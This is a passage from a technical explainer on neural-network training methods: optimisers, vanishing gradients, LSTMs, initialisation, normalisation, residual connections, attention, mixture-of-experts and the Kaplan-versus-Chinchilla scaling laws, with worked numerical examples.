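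An optimiser's advantage over another can also grow with the length of training. Everett and Qiu tested ADANA, which lengthens its momentum window as training proceeds. At twice the standard training length, ADANA needed about 1.6 times as many tokens as Muon. But its gain over AdamW increased by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 for every tenfold increase in training length. In the longest runs it overtook Muon, though anyone who had benchmarked it only at the standard length would have rejected it.

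### Plain SGD again

If weak tuning made AdamW look worse than its successors, it may also have made SGD look worse than Adam. Martin Marek and colleagues argued in 2025 that plain SGD, even without momentum, can train language models stably if the batches are small enough, down to a single text per step. Training this way would require no stored averages.

A small independent test partly supports this. The documentation of Forgather, an open-source training tool, reports runs with about 16,000 tokens per step. SGD did train the model, but its final loss was around 3.0, about 0.26 higher than AdamW's. That is a 30% higher perplexity, a gap many times larger than those between AdamW and Muon. Nesterov momentum made no useful difference. Each step still included many texts, so the test does not rule out that SGD would do better with smaller batches.

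### Use in large models

AdamW was the standard optimiser for nearly a decade. DeepSeek used it to train DeepSeek-V3, and Meta used it to train Llama 3. The best-known exception is Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights that Moonshot AI released in 2025. Moonshot trained it with MuonClip, a version of Muon with a safeguard against runaway values in the attention layers. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) also lists GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, among the models trained with Muon, and NVIDIA lists GLM-5 as well. Developers of closed models seldom disclose their optimisers.

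Muon needed changes to scale from small networks to large ones. The original had no weight decay. Liu's team added it, and Semenov and colleagues found that this version was much better at every size they tried. Large training runs also split each matrix across many processors, which is an obstacle because Newton-Schulz needs the whole matrix at once.

The extra arithmetic is small by comparison. Five iterations take 15 matrix multiplications, which add about 0.5% to the training compute for a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs and a batch of 4 million tokens. The added time can be a bigger problem. *Gram Newton-Schulz*, which presents a faster version of the iteration, warns that the overhead grows rapidly with model size. According to Wen and colleagues, pretraining made up over 95% of the cost of DeepSeek-V3, so a 1.4-fold efficiency gain in that phase, if it held at that scale, would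 have saved about 27% of the total before overheads.

The optimiser used to pretrain a model also affects which one works best for fine-tuning. Qu and colleagues pretrained two models of 561 million weights, one with Adam and one with Muon, and fine-tuned each with both. Each model did better when fine-tuned with the optimiser used in its pretraining. When they fine-tuned Llama 2, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW, on mathematics problems, Adam reached 61.7% accuracy and Muon 57.4%. The gap almost disappeared when they froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices. O'Neill and colleagues got a slightly lower loss from Muon than from AdamW on four commercial fine-tuning tasks, using a learning rate about a third as high, but the answers were no better.

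## Keeping gradients usable in deep networks

Even with Adam, which takes larger steps for weights with small gradients, the size of a gradient matters in a network with many layers, because the gradient can shrink or grow a millionfold on its way back to the first layer. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) reports that researchers had found deep networks hard to train by the late 1980s. *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (Glorot and Bengio, 2010) says that nobody appeared to have trained them successfully before 2006.

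### One factor per layer

In the worked example of backpropagation, the backward pass multiplied the derivative by a weight and then by the slope of the sigmoid, h(1 − h). Every extra layer adds another weight and another slope. In a chain with one unit per layer, let a₁ be the total input to the first unit and a_L the total input to the last. Then

∂E/∂a₁ = ∂E/∂a_L × (w₂s₁)(w₃s₂) … (w_L s_(L−1))

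where each s is the slope of the activation function at that layer. The sigmoid's slope is at most 0.25. If all the weights are 1, passing back through ten layers multiplies the derivative by at most 0.25¹⁰, or about one millionth. A learning rate that suits the last layer then leaves the first almost unchanged.

Larger weights don't reliably help, because they push units towards the flat ends of the sigmoid. Suppose a unit's only input is 1 and its weight is w. The product of the weight and the sigmoid's slope peaks at 0.22 when w is about 1.5, and falls to 0.003 by w = 8.

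The opposite failure, an exploding gradient, occurs when the factors are greater than 1. Recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and feed their previous state back in, are particularly prone to it. Running one over 100 items is like running a 100-layer network whose layers all share the same weights. If the slope is 1, a weight of 0.9 shrinks the gradient to 0.00003 of its original size over 100 steps, while a weight of 1.1 increases it 14,000-fold.

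In his 1991 diploma thesis in Munich, Sepp Hochreiter worked out why gradients vanish. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber summarise the analysis in *Long Short-Term Memory* (1997) and add that raising the learning rate does not solve the problem, because it increases the influence of recent and distant inputs by the same factor, so the recent ones still dominate.

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, showed that vanishing gradients have a deeper cause than a poor choice of activation function. They trained a single recurrent unit to store one bit despite noise at every later step. The unit computes tanh(w × its previous output + input). If w is greater than 1, the unit has two stable states and small disturbances die out, so the memory is reliable. But a derivative measures the effect of a small disturbance, so it shrinks too.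 With w = 1.25, a starting value from their experiments, the stable states are at ±0.71 and a disturbance shrinks to 62% of its size at each step, leaving 0.007% of it after 20 steps. They proved more generally that a system that stores information in stable states like these is either easily upset by noise or has gradients that shrink exponentially with time.

Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2013) proposed a simple remedy for exploding gradients. If the gradient g is longer than a threshold c, the computer replaces it with cg/‖g‖, which has the same direction and length c. Developers of large language models still clip gradients this way. Vanishing gradients have no equally simple remedy, and most of the remedies below change the network itself.

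### An additive path through time

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's solution was the LSTM, a recurrent network built around memory cells. Each cell holds a number s, which it updates by addition:

s := s + i × g
output = o × h(s)

Here g is the new information, squashed into a limited range, and h is another squashing function. The network computes the input gate i and the output gate o from its current input and previous outputs, using sigmoids that keep both gates between 0 and 1. The derivative along the direct path from the old s to the new one is exactly 1, so the gradient along that path neither shrinks nor grows, even over a thousand steps.

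A factor of 1 also means that disturbances never fade, the other half of the trade-off that Bengio and colleagues described. The input gate keeps irrelevant inputs from altering the memory when i is near 0, and the output gate keeps the memory from disturbing the rest of the network when o is near 0.

Hochreiter (1998), in *Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient*, compared methods on a simple task in which the last symbol of a sequence always matches the first. With a gap of 4 steps, an older gradient method succeeded in up to 78% of trials. With a gap of 10, it failed every time, even after 5 million training sequences. At 100 steps, ordinary backpropagation also failed every time, while an LSTM with nearly the same number of weights always succeeded, after about 5,000 sequences.

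Such tasks must be chosen carefully, though. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber found that guessing weights at random solved many of the problems in earlier papers faster than the algorithms those papers proposed. They designed harder problems and reported success with gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

Felix Gers and colleagues soon added a forget gate f, which changes the update to s := fs + ig and lets a cell clear its memory. The derivative along the path becomes f at each step, so if f stays at 0.99, 37% of the gradient remains after 100 steps. The LSTM later became the standard language model, until the transformer replaced it.

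### Layer-wise pretraining and rectified linear units

Interest in deep feedforward networks revived in 2006, when Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues trained them one layer at a time. Each layer first learned, without labels, to model the output of the layer below. Backpropagation then adjusted all the layers. Because the lower layers already had useful features by then, they didn't depend entirely on the small gradients that reached them from above. This layer-by-layer pretraining differs from that of today's language models, which trains all the layers together.

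Glorot and Bengio instead investigated what was going wrong without this help. They trained networks of up to five hidden layers to recognise which shapes appeared in a small image, with nine possible answers. The sigmoid network had a test error of 83%, not much better than guessing. With tanh, whose output ranges from −1 to 1, the error was 27%.

In their explanation, the lower layers at first produce random features that are useless for the task, so training pushes the outputs of the top hidden layer towards 0 to stop them from interfering. Tanh is steepest where its output is 0, so the gradient passes easily, but a sigmoid is flat there, so the layers below stop learning. Networks with four hidden layers eventually escaped this state, but those with five never did.

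The rectified linear unit (ReLU) computes max(0, a), so its slope is 1 when a is positive and 0 otherwise. Along a path of active units of any length, the slopes multiply to 1. Inactive units pass back no gradient, but this does little harm as long as enough other units are active.

*Deep Learning Applied to Computational Mechanics* (2023) reports that experiments in the 1950s found rectification in nerve cells, and that neuroscientists used it in their models years before deep learning adopted it. Kunihiko Fukushima applied it in artificial networks in 1975 and 1980. Sigmoids then replaced it, perhaps because they work better in very small networks. *Deep Feedforward Networks* also attributes the change to a "somewhat superstitious belief" that activation functions must not have corners. Researchers returned to rectification from about 2009.

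*Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) then tested whether layer-wise pretraining was still necessary, mostly using networks with three hidden layers. The table gives test error rates.

| Hidden units | Pretraining | Digits (MNIST) | Photographs (CIFAR-10) | Distorted characters (NISTP) | Toys (NORB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | Yes | 1.16% | 50.79% | 35.89% | 17.66% |
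| Tanh | No | 1.57% | 52.62% | 36.46% | 19.29% |
| Rectified | Yes | 1.20% | 49.96% | 32.86% | 16.46% |
| Rectified | No | 1.43% | 50.86% | 32.64% | 16.40% |

Pretraining still helped a little on the digit and photograph datasets, which had only 50,000 training images each. On the two larger datasets, rectified networks did as well without it. Glorot and colleagues found that pretraining remained useful when most of the data had no labels, but researchers soon abandoned it for ordinary supervised training.

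Later activation functions are mostly smooth relatives of the ReLU. The GELU, from 2016, multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable is below that input, so an input of 1 gives 0.84 and an input of −1 gives −0.16. Many language models use SwiGLU, which Noam Shazeer tested in 2020. It passes one linear function of the input through a smooth activation function, then multiplies the result by a second linear function of the input. Shazeer offered no explanation for its success, which he attributed to "divine benevolence".

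### How large the starting weights should be

Rectified units fix the slopes, but the weights are also factors in the product. Consider a unit that adds up n inputs, each multiplied by an independent random weight with mean 0. The variances of independent terms add, so

variance of the sum = n × variance of a weight × average squared input

If inputs average 0 and the activation function is nearly linear, as tanh is for small inputs, the signal keeps its variance from layer to layer when

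n_in × variance of a weight = 1

The same reasoning applies to the backward pass, except that each unit now collects derivatives from the n_out units it feeds, which gives n_out × variance = 1. A layer with different numbers of inputs and outputs can't satisfy both. Glorot and Bengio compromised:

variance of a weight = 2/(n_in + n_out)

Researchers had usually drawn weights uniformly between −1/√n and 1/√n, which gives them a variance of 1/(3n). Each layer then kept only a third of the signal's variance, so 0.4% was left after five layers. On the shape-recognition task, the new rule cut the tanh network's error from 27% to 16%. On the much easier digits task, it cut the error only from 1.76% to 1.64%.

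ReLUs need a different rule because they set about half of their inputs to zero, which halves the average square. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, therefore doubled the variance:

variance of a weight = 2/n_in

With Glorot and Bengio's rule, the signal in a rectified network loses half its variance at every layer. Its typical size therefore falls by a factor of about 1.4 per layer, or about 33,000 over 30 layers.

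The new rule's effect depended on depth. In a 14-layer network for classifying photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, the error was 33.9% with the older rule and 33.8% with the new one. At 22 layers both rules worked, though the error began to fall sooner with the new one. At 30 layers, the network learned nothing with the older rule but trained with the new one. Even so, the 30-layer network that He and colleagues trained had an error of 38.6%, clearly worse than the 14-layer one.

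### Normalisation and the dispute over why it works

Good starting weights offer no guarantee once training changes them. Batch normalisation, which Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2015, rescales the signals throughout training. For each unit, the computer takes the mean μ and variance σ² of its values over the current batch of examples, then computes

x̂ = (x − μ)/√(σ² + ε)
y = γx̂ + β

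where ε is a tiny constant and the network learns γ and β. If a unit's values on four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8, they become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Doubling all the weights into the unit would double μ and σ too and leave the result unchanged, so an overall change in the size of a layer's weights no longer carries through to the layers above.

With batch normalisation alone, Ioffe and Szegedy's image classifier reached its original accuracy in fewer than half as many training steps. With a higher learning rate and several other changes that normalisation allowed, it needed a fourteenth of the original number. A version with sigmoid activations reached 69.8% accuracy with batch normalisation but never did better than chance without it.

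Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy, who introduced batch normalisation in 2015, believed that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". They argued that each layer has to keep adapting because the layers below it keep changing the distribution of its inputs, and that normalisation keeps that distribution steadier. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this by adding random noise after each normalised layer, with a mean and spread that changed at every step. This made the distributions less stable than in a network without normalisation, yet the noisy network still trained much better than that one and almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalisation.

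This result seriously undermines the original explanation. Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that normalisation makes the loss smoother, so the gradient stays accurate over a longer step and a higher learning rate is safe. They proved versions of this under simplified conditions. Smoothing can't be the full explanation either, because Greg Yang and colleagues proved in 2019 that batch normalisation itself makes gradients explode at the start of training in very deep networks without shortcuts between layers.

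Batch normalisation also makes each example's output depend on the others in its batch, which is awkward when batches are small or texts differ in length. Layer normalisation, from 2016, takes the mean and variance over all the units in a layer for a single example. RMS normalisation, from 2019, skips the mean and divides by the root mean square:

y = γx/√(mean of x² + ε)

If a layer's outputs are 2, 4, 6 and 8, their root mean square is 5.48, and dividing each output by it gives 0.37, 0.73, 1.10 and 1.46. Many recent language models use this version of normalization because it is simpler and slightly faster.

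### Residual connections

With better starting weights and normalisation, networks with dozens of layers could begin to learn, but adding layers still made them worse. He, Zhang and colleagues found in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) that a 56-layer network had a higher error than a 20-layer one on the training images as well as the test images, so overfitting was not the cause. In principle, the deeper network could have copied the shallower one and used its extra layers to pass the signal through unchanged, but gradient descent did not find that solution.

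Their remedy was to make passing the signal through the default:

y = x + F(x)

F is a block of two or three layers, and it only has to learn the change to make to x. If no change is needed, training can simply push the block's weights towards zero. The derivative gains an identity term:

∂y/∂x = I + ∂F/∂x

where I is the identity matrix, or just 1 for a single number. If ∂F/∂x is 0.25 in each of ten blocks, the product is 1.25¹⁰, or about 9, whereas ten plain layers with the same derivative give one millionth. This is the same idea as in the LSTM, applied across layers instead of time steps.

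The product can now grow too large. A hundred such blocks would multiply the gradient by 5 billion. If each block's derivative were only 0.0025, the factor would be 1.28. In 2020 Soham De and Samuel Smith showed that batch normalisation keeps the blocks' contribution small relative to the shortcut at the start of training, which helps explain why batch normalisation and shortcuts work so well together.

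On CIFAR-10, a plain network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while the best residual network of that depth reached 6.4%. Kaiming He and colleagues also trained a residual network with 1,202 layers.

Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that residual connections work by curing vanishing gradients. Their plain networks, those without residual connections, used batch normalisation, and the gradients they measured were a healthy size. They suspected that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly for some other reason.

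*Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* (2019) found the same pattern in simplified networks. Going from 32 to 44 layers made the training loss 3.5 times as high in plain networks and 1.5 times as high in residual ones. This somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the 44-layer plain network could be trained only at a tenth of the learning rate and got no extra passes through the data to compensate.

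Shortcuts between layers predate residual networks. Earlier in 2015, Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Jürgen Schmidhuber had published highway networks, which use LSTM-style gates to mix each layer's input with its output. Kaiming He and colleagues removed the gates, so the shortcut in a residual network has no weights and is always open. They also cited multigrid methods, which numerical analysts had long used to solve equations by computing corrections to a rough solution. Residual networks and transformers had been in use for years when *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) interpreted them as optimisation algorithms written out step by step, with each layer improving the representation a little.

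The 1,202-layer network fitted the training images almost perfectly, but its test error was 7.9%, worse than with 110 layers. He and colleagues attributed this to overfitting. They hadn't used dropout, which Hinton and colleagues introduced in 2012 to reduce overfitting. At each training step, dropout sets a random fraction p of the units to zero and, in the usual version, divides the others by 1 − p to keep the average signal the same. This makes each unit less dependent on particular other units, but it doesn't address vanishing gradients. Developers of large language models often omit dropout from pretraining too, since a model that processes most of its text only once has little chance to overfit.

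### Saving compute and making more compute usable

A better method can reach the same result with less compute, or it can make additional compute useful. The ImageNet experiments by He and colleagues separate these two effects, because their shortcut connections add almost no arithmetic.

| Layers | Multiply-adds per image | Error, plain network | Error, residual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 billion | 27.9% | 27.9% |
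| 34 | 3.6 billion | 28.5% | 25.0% |
| 152 | 11.3 billion | Not reported | 21.4% |

At 18 layers, the residual network learned faster at first than the plain network, but both reached the same accuracy. Someone who tested only that size would have concluded that residual connections save little compute. Doubling the depth, and with it the arithmetic, made the plain network less accurate and the residual network more accurate. Training plain networks three times as long did not fix the problem. The compute-equivalent gain at the larger size may therefore be undefined, because plain networks of this design might not match the residual network's accuracy with any amount of compute.

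The choice of starting weights followed the same pattern. The older and newer rules showed no clear difference in accuracy at 14 layers, but the older one failed completely at 30. Even when the 30-layer network could be trained, it performed worse than the 14-layer one, and extra depth became worthwhile only with residual connections.

Some of these changes did save a lot of compute in training a network of a given size. Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues reported in 2012 that a small network with ReLUs reached a given training error six times as fast as one with tanh. Batch normalisation is the clearest case, but even its largest effect was on the sigmoid network, which could not learn at all without it.

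*Deep Feedforward Networks* attributes most of the improvement between 1986 and 2015 to larger datasets and larger networks. That may be right as a description, but by 2015 some of the larger networks would not have worked without the algorithmic changes, so size alone does not explain their whole advantage. Still, faster hardware could bring large gains without those changes. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues set a record on MNIST with plain backpropagation, a fast graphics processor and distorted copies of the training digits. Their best network had five hidden layers and used neither ReLUs nor layer-wise pretraining.

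The remedies also overlap. In 2019 Hongyi Zhang and colleagues trained residual networks with up to 10,000 layers and no normalisation by choosing the starting weights carefully. Removing one remedy from a modern network may therefore do little damage because the others compensate, even if that remedy was essential when researchers first adopted it.

### Recent changes to normalisation and shortcuts

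Several recent papers have tried to remove normalisation from transformers. In 2025 Jiachen Zhu and colleagues noticed that layer normalisation in trained transformers often maps inputs to outputs along an S-shaped curve. They replaced it with

y = γ tanh(αx) + β

where the network learns α along with γ and β. This needs no means or variances. They trained language models with 7 to 70 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, and the final losses were within about 0.01 of those with RMS normalisation. The larger models needed careful choices for the starting value of α. A follow-up by Mingzhi Chen and colleagues later that year used a different S-shaped curve, the error function, and reported better results than with layer normalisation on images, speech and DNA. S-shaped curves are less dangerous here than in the networks of the 1980s. In most transformers they would sit inside the residual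 blocks, so a flat slope can block the gradient through F but not through the shortcut.

Hyper-connections, which ByteDance researchers proposed in 2024, change the shortcut itself by replacing the single signal x with several parallel copies, often four. The network mixes the copies between layers with a small learned matrix. In one test, a language model trained 1.8 times as fast with hyper-connections. But this learned matrix replaces the identity term, so the gradient again contains a product with one factor per layer. When DeepSeek tried the method on a model with 27 billion weights, the combined matrices amplified signals by up to about 3,000 times and training became unstable.

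At the end of 2025, DeepSeek published a solution that requires each mixing matrix to have no negative entries and to have rows and columns that each add up to 1. Such a matrix can't increase the overall size of a signal, and multiplying two of them gives another of the same kind. For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) by itself gives the matrix with rows (0.82, 0.18) and (0.18, 0.82). DeepSeek enforces the rule by alternately rescaling the rows and the columns, a procedure that Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp analysed in 1967. The procedure stops after a limited number of rounds, so the rule holds only approximately, but the largest amplification still fell to about 1.6. With four copies, the method added 6.7% to the training time.

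In a 2026 design from Moonshot AI, each block receives a weighted average of earlier blocks' outputs instead of their sum, and the weights depend on the input. The company estimated that an ordinary residual network would need 1.25 times as much compute to reach the same loss.

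## Attention, and the balance of model size and data

An LSTM can carry a gradient across a thousand time steps, but it has to read text one token at a time. The transformer removed that restriction in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the efficiency gain they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data.

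### How attention works

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies this list by three learned matrices to get three shorter lists, the token's query, key and value. With the queries of all the tokens stacked as the rows of Q, the keys as the rows of K and the values as the rows of V, the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a query. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to 1, so the output for each token is a weighted average of the values.

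Here is the calculation for the words "the cat slept", with invented numbers and d = 2.

| Token | Query | Key | Value | Weights on "the", "cat", "slept" | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | (2, 0) |
| cat | (1, 1) | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | 0.330, 0.670, 0 | (0.66, 2.68) |
| slept | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.045, 0.768, 0.187 | (0.28, 3.26) |

For "slept", the dot products with the three keys are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by √2 gives 0, 2.83 and 1.41, and softmax turns these into the weights in the last row. Most of the output for "slept" therefore comes from "cat". The zeros in the first two rows come from a mask. A language model has to predict the next token, so the layer sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of 0.

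The division by √d reduces the familiar problem of vanishing gradients. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so with d = 64 scores are typically around 8 in size. Two scores that differ by 8 give weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003, where softmax is almost flat and passes back almost no gradient. After division by 8, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues suspected in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) that these small gradients were why unscaled dot products had worked badly for large d.

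The rest of their network was mostly familiar. Each layer ran eight attention calculations side by side, with separate matrices, then passed every token through a small feedforward network with ReLUs. Both parts had residual connections and layer normalisation. Attention alone ignores word order (swapping "the" and "cat" in the table would leave the output for "slept" unchanged), so they added numbers that encode each token's position. They trained the network with cross-entropy, backpropagation and Adam.

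### What it changes against an LSTM

In an LSTM, information from the first token of a text reaches the thousandth through 999 successive updates, while an attention layer passes both the information and the gradient between the two tokens in one step.

The other difference is that a recurrent network has to process a text in sequence. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, it needs its previous state to compute the next one, in the backward pass as well as the forward pass, so a longer text takes proportionally longer however many processors are available. The rows of the attention formula don't depend on each other, so they can be computed in parallel. Because of the mask, a single pass over a 1,000-token text produces a prediction and a loss at every position. Parallel computation helps only in training, since a transformer still generates text one token at a time.

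Parallel training saves time but doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, so it does not count towards the compute-equivalent gain. The gap between LSTMs and transformers measured in later experiments must therefore come from how much the network learns per operation. But parallel training did make much larger runs practical.

Attention's main drawback is that it compares all pairs of tokens. For n tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers, the arithmetic in an attention layer grows roughly as n²d, compared with nd² for a recurrent layer. At the original model's width of d = 512, ignoring constant factors, an attention layer needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as a recurrent layer for a 50-token sentence and about ten times as much for 5,000 tokens.

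Attention also requires a lot of memory, because the computer keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens while generating text. For a model with 80 layers, each with 64 attention calculations of size 128, this takes 2.6 megabytes per token at 16 bits per number, or 262 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens. A variant from 2019 cuts this to about 4 gigabytes by sharing one set of keys and values among all the calculations in a layer. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, says that this variant performed worse than the original and that later ones recovered most of the loss. The post describes such changes as very important but gives no figure for their effect. A good figure may not exist, since a model that can process a whole book is doing a task that the older one could not do at all.

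### Where attention came from

In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio were translating with recurrent networks. One network compressed the source sentence into a single list of numbers, and another wrote the translation from that list, which worked poorly for long sentences. They let the second network use a weighted average of the first network's states at every source word, with new weights for each word of the translation. A small neural network computed the scores that set these weights. Vaswani and colleagues computed the scores with dot products, which are much faster because they reduce to matrix multiplication, and removed the recurrent networks. The 2022 survey *Attention Mechanism in Neural Networks* describes most of the work in between as modifying attention or applying it to new tasks.

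On English-to-German translation, the larger model in "Attention Is All You Need" scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier result in the paper's comparison was 26.4, from a group of convolutional networks that used more than three times as much training compute.

Schmidhuber traces the idea further back, to networks he described in March 1991, which he calls transformers with "linearized self-attention". In this design, one network changes the weights of another while it runs, by adding products of two learned patterns. In the example above, attention without softmax and scaling gives the output for "slept" as 0 × (2, 0) + 4 × (0, 4) + 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 18). Adding products, as in the 1991 design, gives the same result. Multiplying every entry of a token's value by every entry of its key gives a 2-by-2 matrix. The matrices for the three tokens add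 up to one with rows (3, 1) and (1, 9), and multiplying it by the query (0, 2) also gives (2, 18).

So the 1991 networks contained attention without the softmax. Their matrix stays the same size however long the text is, which saves memory, but everything the network has read must share that space. Softmax attention keeps each token separate and can concentrate almost entirely on one of them. Schmidhuber has a good claim to having built an early relative of the transformer, though the 2017 design descends more directly from Bahdanau's work, which the 2017 paper cites.

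### Mixture-of-experts

In the standard layout, about two thirds of the weights in a transformer's layers are in the feedforward networks. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one such network with many, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A small router scores the experts, keeps the highest-scoring ones and applies softmax to their scores. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and the router keeps two, the output is

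0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₂(x)

where E₁(x) and E₂(x) are the outputs of the chosen experts. The computer never runs the other two. Picking the top two is a discrete step with no derivative, but backpropagation can still train the router through the numbers 0.73 and 0.27. A common failure is that a few experts get most of the tokens, improve faster, and then get even more. Developers counter this with an extra loss term or by adjusting the scores of overused experts.

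Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton introduced mixtures of expert networks in 1991. In 2017 Noam Shazeer and colleagues placed layers with up to thousands of experts between LSTM layers, and the method later moved to transformers. DeepSeek-V3 has to keep all 671 billion of its weights in memory but uses only 37 billion for each token, so training it took about an eighteenth of the arithmetic needed to train a model that used them all. The compute-equivalent gain is much smaller than 18, because a model that used all 671 billion would perform better. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate of about 2 from the literature.

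### Two rules for dividing a budget

For a transformer, the rule of thumb for training compute becomes

C = 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. It leaves out the arithmetic for comparing tokens, which adds only about 2% for a model of width 8,192 reading 2,048 tokens at a time. A developer with a fixed budget C can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot.

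Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights and found that the loss fell along smooth power laws. Doubling the number of weights, with plenty of data, cut the loss by about 5%. Larger models also needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss. For each compute budget, the best result came from training a large model and stopping early, when its loss was still about 10% above where it would have levelled off. The best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, which leaves C^0.27 for data, so ten times the compute called for a model 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data."

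Developers acted on this. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion weights and learned from the same number.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with up to 16 billion weights, and reached a different answer. In one of their three methods, they fixed the budget, varied the model size and looked for the lowest loss, at nine budgets in turn. The best N grew as C^0.49. Another method gave 0.50. The third fitted a formula to all the final losses:

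L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a limited model and the third the penalty for limited data. With C fixed, making N 1% larger makes D about 1% smaller. The size penalty falls by α% and the data penalty rises by β%, so at the best allocation

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND shows that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, the exponent is ½, and model size and data should grow at the same rate. People usually quote the result as a rule of about 20 tokens per weight.

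For Gopher's budget of C = 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the 20-token rule gives C = 120N², where N is the number of weights. The result is 69 billion weights and 1.39 trillion tokens. Kaplan's formula is N = 1.3 billion × C^0.73, where C is the compute needed with small batches, in units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The batch size that Kaplan and colleagues recommend doubles that compute, so half the budget, or 3,333 units, goes into the formula. This gives 485 billion weights and 198 billion tokens. The losses in the table are estimates using E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, from a later correction of the third fit.

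| Allocation | Weights | Tokens | Size penalty | Data penalty | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's rule | 485 billion | 198 billion | 0.042 | 0.154 | 2.013 |
| Gopher as built | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
| 20 tokens per weight | 69 billion | 1.39 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

The first row is the least reliable, because the formula is based on very few runs with so little text per weight. But Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the two rules directly. At 10²¹ FLOP, they trained two models, each close to the size that one of the rules recommended, and the smaller one, with 2.8 billion weights, beat the one with 4.7 billion. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, on about the same compute budget as Gopher. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's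 60.0%. Not quite all of this improvement came from the new allocation, because Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of Adam, and AdamW did better in their own tests.

The two rules agree at about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, where both recommend roughly a billion weights. That is near the top of the range that Kaplan and colleagues had tested, so the mistake did little harm until developers extrapolated far beyond that range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this is one reason the correction took two years, and that another is the expense of the experiments that revealed the mistake.

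Kaplan and colleagues had already noticed that their scaling laws contradicted each other at large scales, because the recommended data grew too slowly to support the predicted loss. They estimated that this would happen at around 10⁴ petaflop-days, give or take a factor of ten, and described that scale as many orders of magnitude away. By the 6ND rule, GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop-days that same year, which is within that range.

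### What was wrong with the first fit

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule for the difference between their result and Kaplan's. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so the learning rate had barely begun to fall when a short run ended. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) tested this by reproducing Kaplan's result and then correcting one thing at a time. In the last row, the learning rate is again constant after warm-up.

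| Set-up | Exponent of C for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's arithmetic | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also matching the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning batch size, learning rate and β₂ for each size, without decay | 0.50 |

(The reproduction starts above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues had adjusted their published exponent for batch size.) The learning-rate decay made little difference. The other errors mostly distorted the results for small models. The last layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, accounts for most of the arithmetic in the smallest models. The warm-up lasted 1.6 billion tokens whatever the model's size, so small models had to train longer than was efficient to get past it. The fixed batch size gave small models only a few hundred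 steps. Poor settings for the small models changed the slope of the whole fitted line, much as untuned baselines had exaggerated the gains from new optimisers.

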